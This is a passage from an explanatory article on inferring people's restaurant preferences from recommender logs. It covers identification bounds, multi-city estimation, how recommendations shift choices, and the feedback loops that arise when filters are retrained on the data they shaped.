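Real menus are less favourable. Suppose a city has six hundred restaurants and each user sees five. If 0.6% of users see both a particular ramen bar and a particular pizzeria and pick the ramen bar, and 0.4% see both and pick the pizzeria, the share of the population that would choose the ramen bar from the pair lies between 0.6% and 99.6%. For the full menu of six hundred, every restaurant's lower bound is zero because nobody has seen that menu. The upper bounds are hardly more useful. If 2% of users see a restaurant and half of them pick something else, it could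 still be the favourite of 99% of the population.

These ranges would remain no matter how many users were observed, because they come from what people never saw. Sampling error is a separate and usually smaller problem. Each bound is the share of users in certain groups, so with 1,000 independent users a bound near 50% has a margin of error of about three percentage points. *Semiparametric inference on identification sets in choice modeling* (2026) develops methods to account for sampling error in bounds on choices from menus missing from the data.

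### How strongly the filter steers

Even an operator that can read every line of its filter's code may not know how well the filter's guesses match people's tastes. The log can help here too. Wang defines the steering probability as the chance that the filter shows M to a person who would pick a from it:

steering probability = d(M, a) / P*(a | M)

If the filter ignored tastes, this would equal the share of all users who saw M. Since d(M, a) is known, bounds on P* give bounds on steering. In the delivery example, half of all users saw each menu, so the benchmark is 50% throughout.

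| People who would pick | Chance that they saw that menu |
|---|---|
| a from {a, b} | 10% |
| b from {a, b} | 90% |
| a from {a, b, c} | 90% to 100% |
| b from {a, b, c} | 10% to 100% |

An analyst who knew nothing about the app's code could conclude that it steers people who favour Aki towards the longer menu, because even the lowest possible figure, 90%, is well above 50%. The last row is inconclusive. The true figure is 10%, but if the 450 people who picked Bella Napoli from the shorter menu all preferred Chiyo, then everyone who would pick Bella Napoli from the longer menu saw that menu. There is no row for Chiyo because nobody picked it, and the app may have no users who would.

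The analyst can also express steering as the ratio of the steering probability to the benchmark, P(a | M) / P*(a | M). The ratio is above 1, meaning that a restaurant's share on a menu is too high, exactly when the filter gives that menu to the restaurant's fans more often than to other people.

### Recovering exact answers from several cities

The bounds hold however the filter assigns menus. Wang shows that an analyst can get exact answers instead by comparing several populations, which he calls markets, if two assumptions hold. The same rule must assign menus in every market, and a person's chance of seeing a menu must be above zero and depend only on what they would pick from it. Two people who would both pick Aki from {a, b} must therefore have the same chance of seeing {a, b}, however they rank the restaurants they wouldn't pick.

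Under these assumptions, a single number g(M, a) describes how often the filter shows M to people who would pick a from it. In each city,

d(M, a) = g(M, a) × P*(a | M).

The log records the left side, but both factors on the right are unknown. However, g is the same in every city, and in each city the P* values for a menu must add up to 1. Since dividing each d by its g gives P*, the values of d/g for the menu must also add up to 1. This gives one equation per city, with the values of 1/g as the unknowns.

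Wang's example has three cities. City 1 is the one above, and the other two also have people who like Chiyo best, Aki second and Bella Napoli last.

| Ranking, best to worst | City 1 | City 2 | City 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aki, Bella Napoli, Chiyo | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Bella Napoli, Aki, Chiyo | 50% | 40% | 70% |
| Chiyo, Aki, Bella Napoli | 0% | 30% | 10% |

The app shows all three restaurants to 90% of the people who like Aki or Chiyo best and to 10% of those who like Bella Napoli best. The analyst doesn't know these percentages or the rankings and sees only the following log.

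| Menu and choice | City 1 | City 2 | City 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b}, picked a | 5% | 6% | 3% |
| {a, b}, picked b | 45% | 36% | 63% |
| {a, b, c}, picked a | 45% | 27% | 18% |
| {a, b, c}, picked b | 5% | 4% | 7% |
| {a, b, c}, picked c | 0% | 27% | 9% |

For the menu {a, b}, let u be 1/g for Aki and v be 1/g for Bella Napoli. The first two cities give

0.05u + 0.45v = 1

0.06u + 0.36v = 1

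The only solution is u = 10 and v = 10/9, so the app shows {a, b} to 10% of the people who would pick Aki from it and 90% of those who would pick Bella Napoli. If everyone in City 2 saw this menu, 0.06 × 10, or 60%, would choose Aki, but only 14% of those who actually saw it did.

The menu {a, b, c} has three unknowns, so solving for them requires data from all three cities. The solution is g = 0.9 for Aki, 0.1 for Bella Napoli and 0.9 for Chiyo. If everyone in City 2 saw all three restaurants, 40% would choose Bella Napoli, compared with 7% of those who did see them. The method also determines the shares that the bounds left open in City 1. Exactly half the population there would choose Aki from the longer menu, and nobody would choose Chiyo.

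If the analyst arranges the log for one menu as a table with a row for each city and a column for each option, the equations have a single solution only if the rank of the table equals the number of options. This requires at least as many cities as options, so for a list of five restaurants, the analyst needs at least five cities where the app has shown that same list. The cities must also differ in their tastes, because a city whose tastes match another's, or are a blend of two others', adds no new information.

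The analyst can test this version, unlike the random utility model on its own. The recovered values of g must lie between 0 and 1. For each ranking in the population, the chances of seeing the different menus must add up to 1. In each city, some mix of rankings must be able to produce the recovered choice probabilities. Any cities beyond the minimum provide a further check, as City 3 does for the shorter menu, where 0.03 × 10 + 0.63 × 10/9 equals 1. If a check fails, the analyst knows that at least one assumption is false, but not which.

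### Whether the filter depends only on the predicted pick

Wang defends the second assumption by noting that platforms often choose what to show by predicting what a person will click or buy. This fairly describes a salesman who chooses a brochure by guessing what the client will order from it, but not the common filter that scores each restaurant separately and shows the top few. Suppose an app knows everyone's tastes and shows each person their two favourite restaurants. Someone who ranks Aki first, Bella Napoli second and Chiyo third sees Aki and Bella Napoli. Someone who ranks Aki first, Chiyo second and Bella Napoli third sees Aki and Chiyo. Both would pick Aki from a menu of Aki and Bella Napoli, but only the first person could be shown that menu.

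The delivery example satisfies the assumption only because nobody ranks Chiyo first and Bella Napoli second. Such a person would pick Chiyo from the longer menu, as would someone who ranks Chiyo first and Aki second, so the app would have to show that menu to both of them equally often. Since there are only two menus, it would also have to show them the shorter one equally often. But the first person would pick Bella Napoli from the shorter menu, and the second would pick Aki. By the second assumption, everyone who would pick Aki from the shorter menu would then have the same chance of seeing it as everyone who would pick Bella Napoli. The app could no longer steer sushi lovers and pizza lovers to different menus.

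### Whether the cities share a rule

Wang finds it natural that a company would use a successful rule everywhere, but acknowledges that the first assumption fails if the company deliberately runs different rules in different markets, for example in an A/B test. The assumption also fails if the company makes local adjustments. Grab (2023), whose GrabFood service delivers across Southeast Asia, explains that its country teams customise sections of the app to suit local tastes. Recommendation models can also differ between countries because of how developers train them. *From Transfer to Collaboration* (2026) uses data from Amazon's marketplaces in different countries to compare models trained separately for each market, models trained jointly, and models adapted to a target market afterwards. Of these, only a jointly trained model with no local adaptation is likely to come close to a common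 rule.

A small test in one city can cause large errors in the estimates for both. Suppose the team in City 2 tries a version of the filter that steers less, and shows {a, b} to 20% of the people who would pick Aki from it and 80% of those who would pick Bella Napoli. City 2's log then has 12% of users picking Aki from that menu and 32% picking Bella Napoli. If an analyst combined this log with City 1's, they would calculate that the app shows the menu to 29% of the people who would pick Aki and 54% of those who would pick Bella Napoli. Both figures are possible probabilities, so nothing looks wrong. But the analyst would also calculate that 17% of City 1 and 41% of City 2 would choose Aki from {a, b}, when the true shares are 50% and 60%.

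The simple bounds can expose such mistakes because they don't depend on a common rule. In City 1, both bounds on the share are 50%, which rules out 17%. In City 2, they run from 36% to 60%, so an analyst who checked only that city would have accepted the wrong answer. Calculating the bounds for every city first is therefore worthwhile, even when the analyst intends to rely on the exact method.

Retraining can break the assumption even if nobody intends to treat the cities differently. If the operator retrains a separate filter in each city on that city's choices, the rules will become different over time. If the operator instead updates one filter for all the cities at the same time, the cities can still share a rule within each version.

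The same code can produce different rules, because g describes how often people with certain tastes see a menu, and a filter has to infer those tastes from past behaviour. The app may recognise 90% of sushi lovers in a city where it has operated for years, but barely more than half in a city where it launched last month, because it has so few orders there. Chen and colleagues report that Uber Eats used to take a day or more to account for a user's latest actions and now takes a few seconds, which particularly helped with users who had little history. Faster updates also make versions harder to separate, since a single click can change a user's next menu while the code stays the same.

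An operator that can't assume a common rule may be able to use the randomness in its own filter. Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, propose logging an item the algorithm could have shown but didn't, along with how likely it was to be shown relative to the item the user saw. These records make it possible to estimate how content features affect users, even if unrecorded tastes influenced which items the algorithm considered. Wang's analyst has no such information about individual users and must rely on differences between cities.

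Wang leaves open what happens when the menus a person sees depend partly on their past choices. The filter's rule may then change while the analyst is trying to estimate it. He suggests that the platform's learning might produce enough variation to identify people's preferences, but he doesn't prove this.

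## How people respond to being shown a selection

The methods described so far assume that a filter changes which restaurants a diner sees but not how she judges them. In Wang's delivery example, half the users saw Chiyo on their menus, and this didn't change their opinion of any of the three restaurants. But an assistant presents its list as advice, so the diner may take a restaurant's place on the list as a sign that it is good. She may also treat the assistant's suggestion as the default and worry that she'll regret going elsewhere. Either way, her choice partly reflects the assistant's opinion, and a researcher can't separate that opinion from hers using a log of shown menus.

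### A place on the list as a sign of quality

Suppose the diner gives any unfamiliar restaurant a 30% chance of being good, and believes that the assistant lists half of the good restaurants that match her request and a tenth of the mediocre ones. Out of 100 unfamiliar restaurants that match, she expects it to list 15 good ones and 7 mediocre ones. Seeing a restaurant on the list therefore raises her estimate that it is good to 15/22, or 68%, while noticing that one was left out lowers her estimate to 15/78, or 19%. She learns almost nothing from the list about a place where she has eaten twenty times, so inclusion should matter most for the options people know least.

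This effect is hard to measure because recommending something also draws attention to it. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, separated the two in a field experiment on MovieLens, a non-commercial website that predicts how its users will rate films. People use the site to find films but watch them elsewhere.

For each user, the researchers took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and split them, in order of rating, into groups of three. They randomly assigned one film from each group to a recommendation set, one to an exposure set and one to a control set. When users returned to the site, a survey showed them the titles and posters of ten films from the first two sets. It asked what rating they expected to give each film and how sure they were, but didn't show the site's prediction. The home page then showed eight "top picks"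 with predicted ratings, all from the recommendation set. The survey made users consider the films in the exposure set without recommending them.

The experiment ran for about six months in 2021, and the main analysis covers 1,006 users. The table gives the share of films they watched, counting only groups in which the site had recommended or asked about at least one film.

| Set | Stricter measure of watching | Any new rating |
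|---|---|---|
| Control | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Exposure | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| Recommendation | 3.2% | 3.6% |

Exposure accounts for only a tenth of the gap between the recommendation and control sets on the stricter measure, and nearly half on the looser one. The stricter measure is more convincing because it requires that the user either had earlier marked the film as unwatched or gave an approximate date for watching it. The looser one counts every new rating, even though the survey asked people to rate any film they had already seen.

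Some films in the exposure set never appeared in a survey, which could make exposure look weaker than it is. Aridor and colleagues therefore also compared similar films that had all appeared in surveys. Users watched 2.7% of the films the site had recommended and 1.5% of the others. Attention may still explain part of this gap, since a film can return to the home page on several visits and is then harder to forget than a poster in a survey.

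Recommendations also led people to find out more about films, raising the chance that a user opened a film's details page from 1.2% to 5.7%, while exposure alone had no effect. Recommendations didn't change users' beliefs on average, but users who had been very unsure about a film became slightly surer, and their expected ratings moved towards the site's prediction. Even for the least certain users, the gap between expected and predicted ratings shrank by only about a twentieth of a point on a five-point scale, which seems too little to explain so much extra viewing. However, the researchers could measure this change only for films that users still hadn't watched, which leaves out the cases where a recommendation had been most persuasive.

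*The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the study, concludes that recommendations influence people more by giving them information than by widening what they consider, particularly when they are less experienced consumers. This fits the arithmetic in the diner example, where a place on the list means more to someone who knows less.

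### Hotels in random order

With hotel bookings, however, a high position in the list seems to attract clicks without making people like the hotel more. In the experiment analysed in *The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2018), the travel site Expedia showed some travellers its usual ranking and others the hotels in random order. Travellers who saw a random list were more likely to click on hotels nearer the top, but once they had clicked on a hotel, its position had no effect on whether they booked it. Ursu's 2016 dissertation of the same name, which describes the data (166,036 searches over eight months), also reports that under Expedia's usual ranking, hotels nearer the top were booked more often even among people who had clicked on them. A learner with only logs from the usual ranking could easily have concluded that a high position makes people like a hotel more, when in fact Expedia was placing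 the more suitable hotels higher.

Travellers might click less on lower hotels because they expect them to be worse, or because scrolling takes effort. To find out which, Ursu looked at advertisements for unnamed discounted hotels, which Expedia often inserted at certain places in the list. Each advertisement pushed the hotels below it down a place but gave travellers no reason to think less of them. Travellers were still less likely to click on hotels that had been pushed down, which suggests that effort was the reason. Using a model, Ursu estimated the average effect of one position at $1.92.

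The finding about bookings has a weakness, because people who click on the twentieth hotel may differ from those who click on the first. Someone who scrolls that far before clicking probably has a particular reason to want that hotel. If a high position also made hotels a little more attractive, the two effects could cancel out.

There are several possible reasons why the MovieLens results look so different:

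- Ursu studied position on a list, whereas the MovieLens experiment studied selection. Nobody had picked out the hotels at the top of a random list, but MovieLens presented its eight films as top picks.
- A hotel's page shows its price and features, so position may have little to add for someone who has read it. A person can't be sure about a film until they have watched it.
- MovieLens bases its predictions on each user's own ratings and has nothing to sell. Expedia earns money from bookings, so travellers may trust its choices less.
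- Ursu's result concerns people who had already clicked. The MovieLens figures count every film in a set, and some of the extra viewing presumably came from extra visits to details pages.

An assistant's restaurant list is more like the top picks than like the random hotels, because the assistant chose the restaurants for this particular diner and she won't know how good the food is until she eats it.

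Commercial sites can also influence purchases through the information they show about quality. *Culling the Herd* describes an experiment in which a telecoms company randomly varied the order of films in its "most popular" menu and the number of likes beside them. Over 24 weeks, 22,043 users rented films from the menu, and films sold more when the company displayed more likes.

People may also judge the recommender by what it lists. *The Decoy Effect and Recommendation Systems* reports laboratory experiments in which adding a decoy raised demand for the target product when the recommendations weren't personalised, as in the usual attraction effect, but lowered it when they were. The paper suggests that a decoy among recommendations can make the whole system look unreliable. If the decoy were then removed and the target's share rose, a learner using Manzini and Mariotti's model would wrongly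 infer that people had preferred the decoy to the target.

### Suggestions that are costly to reject

A diner may follow an assistant's suggestion even if it doesn't change her opinion of the restaurant. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a person who feels worse about a mistake when it goes against an algorithm's advice. Its main example is a judge who hesitates to release a defendant after an algorithm recommends jail, because the judge will be blamed if the defendant commits another crime.

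In the model, a person chooses between a safe action and a risky one. In a restaurant version, the safe action is to go back to a familiar bistro and the risky one is to try a new ramen bar. Staying with the bistro when the ramen bar would have been good costs her c₁, and going to the ramen bar when it is bad costs her c₂. Without advice, she tries the ramen bar if she thinks the chance that it is bad is at most

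c₁ / (c₁ + c₂).

If the assistant recommends the bistro and she has a bad meal at the ramen bar, she suffers an extra loss d₂, which lowers the threshold to c₁ / (c₁ + c₂ + d₂). If it recommends the ramen bar and she misses a good meal there by going to the bistro, she suffers an extra loss d₁, which raises the threshold to (c₁ + d₁) / (c₁ + c₂ + d₁). The table gives the thresholds when all four losses equal 1.

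| The assistant recommends | She tries the ramen bar if the chance that it is bad is at most |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 |
| The bistro | 1/3 |
| The ramen bar | 2/3 |

These chances already account for anything she learned from the recommendation. If she puts the chance of a bad meal at 40%, she will go to the ramen bar when the assistant recommends nothing and to the bistro when it recommends the bistro.

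A learner that overlooks the additional loss will misread both decisions. If she follows the advice and goes to the bistro, the learner will conclude that she put the chance of a bad meal above 1/2, when her estimate could have been anything above 1/3. If she goes to the ramen bar against the advice, the learner will conclude only that her estimate was 1/2 or below, when it must have been 1/3 or below. So following a recommendation is weaker evidence of what a person wants than it appears, and rejecting one is stronger.

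McLaughlin and Spiess show that people in this model follow recommendations too often, which hides information they have and the algorithm lacks. They suggest that an algorithm should sometimes withhold uncertain recommendations. This would also help a learner, because people would then have to rely on their own information.

It is unclear how well the model applies to diners. Nobody audits their choice of restaurant, so the case for applying it depends on the model's other motivation, which is that people feel losses more strongly than gains and may measure both relative to a recommendation. If they do, a recommendation should still influence diners when they know the restaurants well, even though it should be less useful to them as a sign of quality.

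### When only one option is left

A filter can also restrict people so much that they resent it. In *Give Me a Choice*, Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024) tested this with 274 people who supervised simulated delivery drones. Each participant watched ten videos in which a drone ran into a problem, such as strong winds or a low battery, and had seven seconds to choose an action. The screen always showed six actions, but depending on the group, a simulated AI left one, two, four or all six selectable and greyed out the rest. In the first nine videos, exactly one action would save the drone, and the AI never greyed it out.

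People who could select only one action decided faster and made more correct decisions than the other groups. Their higher accuracy is unsurprising because that action was always right. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups with two, four and six actions. People with one action felt less autonomous than every other group, and found the task less meaningful than those with two or six. On a seven-point scale, the estimated gap in perceived autonomy between the one-action and six-action groups grew from 0.45 after the first video to 0.95 after the fifth, and was 0.88 after the ninth.

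Among people who had a choice, accuracy was about five percentage points higher for each additional point of perceived autonomy. This doesn't show that autonomy improves decisions, because participants found out after each video whether they had saved the drone, and doing well may have made them feel more in control.

In a log, people in the one-action group would appear to agree with the AI almost every time, but their choices contain no information about what they preferred. People felt clearly more autonomous with just two options than with one, which is encouraging for short lists. The loss of autonomy might be smaller with a restaurant assistant, because diners don't see the restaurants it has removed, whereas the participants could see the actions they weren't allowed to choose.

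People who feel restricted may also change what they tell the system. Faas and colleagues cite a case study of loan officers who had to enter applicants' details into an AI system and pass on its decision. Some began to manipulate the details to influence the decision. A diner tired of seeing steakhouses might falsely tell an assistant that she is vegan, and the learner would be wrong about her diet as well as her taste in restaurants.

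### Telling attention from preference

*Essays on Consumer Choice and Social Preference* (Cheung, 2022) includes work with Masatlioglu on how to tell whether recommendations make people aware of options or make them like those options more. In their models, the person can choose any option on the menu, and only the set of recommended options changes.

In the attention model, recommendations make a person aware of other options. She compares these with the option she would have chosen without recommendations, and picks the best according to a fixed ranking. In the preference model, she is already aware of every option, but a recommendation can move an option up her ranking. The attention model can't explain the choices in this table, but the preference model can.

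| The assistant recommends | She picks | The attention model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Ramen bar | Ramen bar |
| Pizzeria | Pizzeria | Pizzeria |
| Ramen bar | Ramen bar | Ramen bar |
| Both | Ramen bar | Pizzeria |

If she switches to the pizzeria only because she has learned that it exists, she must like it better than the ramen bar, so recommending the ramen bar as well shouldn't send her back there. In the preference model, she may rank a recommended ramen bar first, then a recommended pizzeria, then an unrecommended ramen bar, then an unrecommended pizzeria.

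Both models imply that her choice stays the same if the assistant stops recommending an option she didn't pick. The attention model also implies what Cheung and Masatlioglu call the Sandwich Property. If she makes the same choice with a smaller set of recommendations and with a larger set that contains it, she makes that choice with every set in between. Her choices here violate this property, because she picks the ramen bar when the assistant recommends nothing and when it recommends both, but not when it recommends only the pizzeria.

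This test would be difficult to run on one diner, because she may remember the pizzeria once the assistant has told her about it. An operator could instead give different recommendations to randomly chosen groups and compare their choices. For this purpose, Cheung and Masatlioglu also give logit versions of both models. In the preference version, a recommendation multiplies an option's weight by a factor of at least 1. In the attention version, each person chooses among the recommended options and their original choice, with probabilities proportional to the options' weights.

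Suppose 25% of people choose the pizzeria, 50% the ramen bar and 25% the bistro without recommendations. The assistant then recommends the pizzeria. In the preference version, the pizzeria's weight triples. In the attention version, the weights are 3 for the pizzeria, 12 for the ramen bar and 2 for the bistro.

| | No recommendation | Pizzeria recommended, preference version | Pizzeria recommended, attention version |
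|---|---|---|---|
| Pizzeria | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Ramen bar | 50% | 33% | 40% |
| Bistro | 25% | 17% | 10% |

The pizzeria's share doubles in both versions, so the operator can't tell them apart from that alone. In the preference version, the other two restaurants each lose a third of their customers. In the attention version, the ramen bar loses a fifth of its customers and the bistro loses three fifths, because the bistro's customers are more likely to prefer the pizzeria once they know about it than the ramen bar's customers are.

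This comparison depends on the logit model's independence of irrelevant alternatives. If the pizzeria and the bistro served similar food, a boost to the pizzeria's appeal could also take more customers from the bistro, and the operator would mistake a change in preferences for a change in attention.

### What the learner has to add

In the simplest extension, the learner gives each option a in a logit model a weight w(a) and a boost r(a) that applies when the assistant recommends it. If the assistant recommends everything on the shown menu M,

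P(a | M) = w(a) · r(a) / (sum of w · r for all options on M).

If the boost is the same for every listed restaurant, it cancels out when they are compared with each other, and the learner can still estimate relative weights from the shown menus. But if the diner can also book nothing or go somewhere that isn't on the list, a learner that ignored the boost would overestimate how much she likes the listed restaurants compared with those alternatives.

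The boost probably isn't the same for every option, since recommendations seem to matter more when people are unsure. Say the ramen bar has a weight of 4 and the diner knows it well, so its boost is 1. The pizzeria has a weight of 2, but she has never been there, so its boost is 3. On a list of the two, she picks the pizzeria 60% of the time. The learner would give the pizzeria 1.5 times the ramen bar's weight, although without the recommendation she would choose the ramen bar twice as often.

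More data from the same lists can't correct this, because the diner's choices from them depend only on the product of weight and boost. The learner also needs to see the diner choose among the same restaurants without the assistant's endorsement, for instance on an ordinary map. Zielnicki and colleagues do something similar for Netflix. Their model has a separate term for the appeal that a recommendation adds to a title, which they estimate from chance variation in who gets each recommendation. Without such variation, the learner would have to assume how the boost depends on things it can observe, such as whether the diner has been to the restaurant before.

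Whether the learner should remove the boost from its estimate of her preferences depends on what caused the boost. If the assistant correctly told her that an unfamiliar pizzeria was good, her choice may be a better guide to what she will enjoy than the one she would have made alone. If she followed the assistant's suggestion only to avoid regretting a mistake, the boost is weak evidence of her taste in food. Her rating after the meal could help distinguish these cases, but only for restaurants she visited.

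The boost can also change as the filter improves. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues report an experiment with 8.5 million Netflix users in which better recommendations made users rely on them more. An operator would therefore have to measure the boost again after such an improvement. Otherwise, the learner would count users' growing trust in the filter as a growing liking for whatever it recommends.

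## What happens when the filter is retrained on the choices it shaped

When an operator retrains a filter on choices from the filter's own menus, a mistake can survive any amount of new data. To see how, suppose that the diner's tastes never change, that she considers everything on the list, and that a place on the list doesn't make a restaurant more attractive to her. Any error in the estimates then belongs to the learner. The retraining loop works like this:

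1. The learner starts with an estimated weight for every restaurant.
2. The filter shows the k restaurants with the highest estimates.
3. The operator records which of them the diner picks.
4. The learner re-estimates the weights from the whole log.
5. The loop returns to step 2 with the new estimates.

### An example with two places on the list

Restaurants A, B and C again have true weights of 4, 2 and 1, and the list has room for two. After a few unlucky early choices, the learner estimates the weights as 0.5, 2 and 1. The estimates for B and C are correct, but A is ranked last, so the filter shows {B, C} for the next 300 rounds.

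| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True weight | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| First estimate | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Expected picks in 300 rounds | 0 | 200 | 100 |
| New estimate, using the shown menus | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| New estimate, assuming the full menu | 0 | 2 | 1 |

If the learner uses the shown menus, the 300 choices give it no information about A, so its estimate for A stays at 0.5 and the filter shows {B, C} again. If the learner assumes the full menu, it counts 300 rejections of A and the estimate drops to zero, as it did for restaurant D, which the filter never showed. Each further round makes this learner more confident in that estimate, although A would get 57% of the choices from the full menu.

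Both learners predict that B will get two thirds of the picks and C one third, which is what happens. Setting aside part of the log as a test wouldn't expose the error, because the same filter produced that part too.

Such a test can even favour the wrong model. Suppose an engineer proposes a new model with the true weights, and the operator checks how often each model's top restaurant is the one the diner picked. The old model scores 200 out of 300 and the new one scores zero, because its top restaurant, A, was never on the list. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) warn in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* that tests on such data favour systems similar to the one that produced the data. It would be fairer to have each model rank only the two restaurants on the list, but both would rank B first and tie, giving the operator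 no reason to switch.

### When the loop corrects itself

The loop is more likely to correct its errors if the diner can also book nothing. If that option has a weight of 1, then in 400 visits to {B, C} she will book B about 200 times, C about 100 times and nothing about 100 times. The learner can then compare each listed restaurant with booking nothing, and so detect that it has overrated one.

Suppose the first estimates were 1.5 for A, 3 for B and 2 for C. A is still last, so the filter still leaves it out. After 400 visits, the estimates for B and C have fallen to 2 and 1. A's estimate is still 1.5, which is now the second highest, so the next list is {A, B}, and the learner soon finds that A's weight is 4. If A's first estimate had been 0.5, it would have stayed below C's true weight of 1, and A would have returned only if chance had pushed C's estimate below 0.5. A learner that uses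 the shown menus therefore tends to correct overestimates, because the filter keeps showing overrated restaurants, but it may never correct an underestimate, because the filter can keep leaving that restaurant out.

Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, work out when this happens to a greedy algorithm, which always takes the option that currently looks best. It can get stuck if there is a "decoy", a set of payoffs that the learner can't rule out in advance, in which an inferior option has its real payoff but is the best option. The algorithm can then choose the inferior option forever, because the payoffs it observes never contradict the decoy. If there is no decoy, the algorithm's total loss compared with always choosing the best option grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

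For example, say an assistant suggests one restaurant at a time, and the diner books A 80% of the time and B 67% of the time. If the learner thinks B is the best and expects her to book it 67% of the time, her behaviour will keep confirming this. If the learner knew that she would book the best restaurant 80% of the time, B's 67% would show that a better one existed, but operators seldom know that rate.

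Slivkins and colleagues find that the greedy algorithm commonly fails when it faces the same problem every round. It can succeed when users vary enough and payoffs depend on shared features in a simple way, because serving one diner can then teach it about a restaurant it would never have shown another diner. They prove only that the chance of getting stuck is above zero, and acknowledge that it may be very small.

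The diner may also find A without the filter's help. Suppose that, besides her 300 picks from the list, she makes 35 bookings by searching among all three restaurants, and chooses A 20 times, B 10 times and C 5 times. A learner that records the menu for each booking will recover the true weights of 4, 2 and 1, and A will go onto the list. A learner that assumes she always chose from all three restaurants will use the combined totals of 20, 210 and 105, and leave A last. It would rank A above C only if more than 7/16 of her bookings came from searches.

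### Why a stable filter may not be the best one

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, provide a general way to describe filters that settle on a wrong answer. They study predictions that affect the outcomes being predicted. Write D(θ) for the data that result from using a model with parameters θ, and Loss(θ, D) for the model's average error on data D. Retraining finds the θ with the lowest loss on the data that the previous model produced. The two definitions they distinguish are:

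Stable model: θ* minimises Loss(θ, D(θ*))

Optimal model: θ* minimises Loss(θ, D(θ))

A stable model is the best fit to the data it produces, so retraining gives back the same model. To find the optimal model, the operator has to judge each candidate on the data that candidate would produce, which a log from the current filter doesn't contain.

If the learner assumes each choice was made from the full menu, all three possible lists in the restaurant example are stable, because the restaurant left off the list is never chosen.

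| List | Learner guesses her pick correctly | List lacks what she would pick from the full menu |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 67% | 14% |
| A and C | 80% | 29% |
| B and C | 67% | 57% |

The list of A and B serves the diner best. But if the operator measures loss by wrong guesses, the model that is optimal by that measure shows A and C, because her choices are easiest to predict when one option is much better than the other. An operator that wants good lists would have to measure something like the last column, which it can't calculate from a log of {B, C}.

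Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and the same numbers work for a ramen bar. Suppose half the diners are ramen fans, who would book it 70% of the time, while the others would book it 30% of the time. The assistant displays its prediction, and for each percentage point the prediction is above or below 50%, the booking rate rises or falls by a fifth of a point. If it predicts 70% for the fans, 74% of them book. Retraining raises the prediction to 74%, then 74.8%, and it settles at 75%, where it matches the booking rate. But the model with the lowest average squared error predicts 83% for fans and 17% for everyone else. Only 77% of fans then book, so the prediction is too high, but its stronger influence makes people's behaviour more predictable and lowers the error from 0.188 to 0.183. Retraining can't find this model because each round fits the latest data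 as if new predictions wouldn't change what people do.

They also prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the loss function is curved enough and a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. With one more condition on the loss, every stable model is also close to an optimal one. A list of the top k restaurants violates the small-change condition, because a tiny change in one estimate can take a restaurant off the list. There may then be more than one stable filter.

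Even when retraining converges, it can reach the worst possible model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example in which the only stable model is the one with the highest loss. With one choice of constants, each round of retraining shrinks the model's single parameter by a quarter, so it approaches zero, where the loss is greatest. The paper compares a stable model to an echo chamber, in which people hear their ideas confirmed without learning whether those ideas hold up elsewhere.

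### What simulations have found

Chaney and colleagues simulated this loop with 100 people whose liking for each item never changed. Ten new items arrived each round. Each person then chose one item they hadn't already had, based on its place in the ranking and a slightly inaccurate estimate of how much they would like it. The researchers tried several kinds of filter, training each one either once, after 50 rounds, or every round after the tenth.

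They measured how much each person's choices overlapped with those of the most similar person, and compared this with the overlap under a filter that knew everyone's tastes perfectly. Filters trained once made people's choices slightly more alike, but the effect soon faded. With retraining, every filter except one that ranked items at random made choices more alike than the perfect filter did. The overlap kept growing, without a matching gain in how much people liked what they chose. People who liked their choices less generally showed more of this excess overlap.

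Since tastes were fixed, the growing overlap can't reflect a change in what people wanted. However, some of the difference may arise because the filters trained once had 50 rounds of unfiltered choices to learn from, while the retrained ones started with only ten.

#### The diversity paradox

Some studies have found that recommendations make each person's consumption more varied while concentrating overall consumption on fewer items. Researchers call this the diversity paradox. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, tested it with simulations based on real data from Amazon and the music site Last.fm. After they removed less active users, the Amazon data covered 1,021 people and 1,448 items, and the Last.fm data covered 366 people and 9,254 artists.

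In each simulated choice, a person uses the filter with a fixed probability, the adoption rate. If they do, they pick from its list of 20 items, favoring those with higher scores. Otherwise they choose from their own set of generally popular items (40%), items they have often chosen before (40%) and unfamiliar ones (20%). They choose from this set according to a logit model, in which an item's appeal depends on its popularity, a bonus for rarity and random noise. The researchers tested eight kinds of filter at adoption rates of 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 100%, and retrained them every month for two simulated years.

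The Gini coefficient measures how concentrated choices are. It is 0 if people choose all items equally often and approaches 1 if a few items get nearly all the choices. With one filter on the Amazon data, the coefficient rose from 0.71 when nobody used the filter to 0.95 when everybody always did. The overlap between people's purchases more than doubled with three of the eight filters. On Last.fm, the overlap rose by at most about 15%, and with one filter it fell slightly.

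When Barlacchi and colleagues followed each simulation month by month, individual variety fell at every adoption rate. At the end of the two years, though, individuals had usually consumed a more varied mix if they relied on the filter more, especially on Last.fm. The researchers conclude that this apparent gain, which resembles the paradox, is an illusion created by looking only at the end.

The filter can't be responsible for all of that decline, because variety also fell when the adoption rate was 0% and nobody used it. The simulation also updates people's own choice model every month, which generally makes popular items more appealing to them, so they narrow their choices even without the filter. Unlike the simulation by Chaney and colleagues, this one doesn't hold preferences fixed, so it can't separate the learner's errors from changes in the simulated people.

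#### Restaurants that lose their visitors

*Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of retraining more cleanly. The researchers simulated where 4,000 to 8,000 residents in each of four US metropolitan areas would eat, using the residents' real schedules from phone location data. For each trip, a filter listed up to 20 places that were within reach and not full. Every week for about three years, the researchers retrained the filter on the previous four months of visits. In a control version, they trained it only once.

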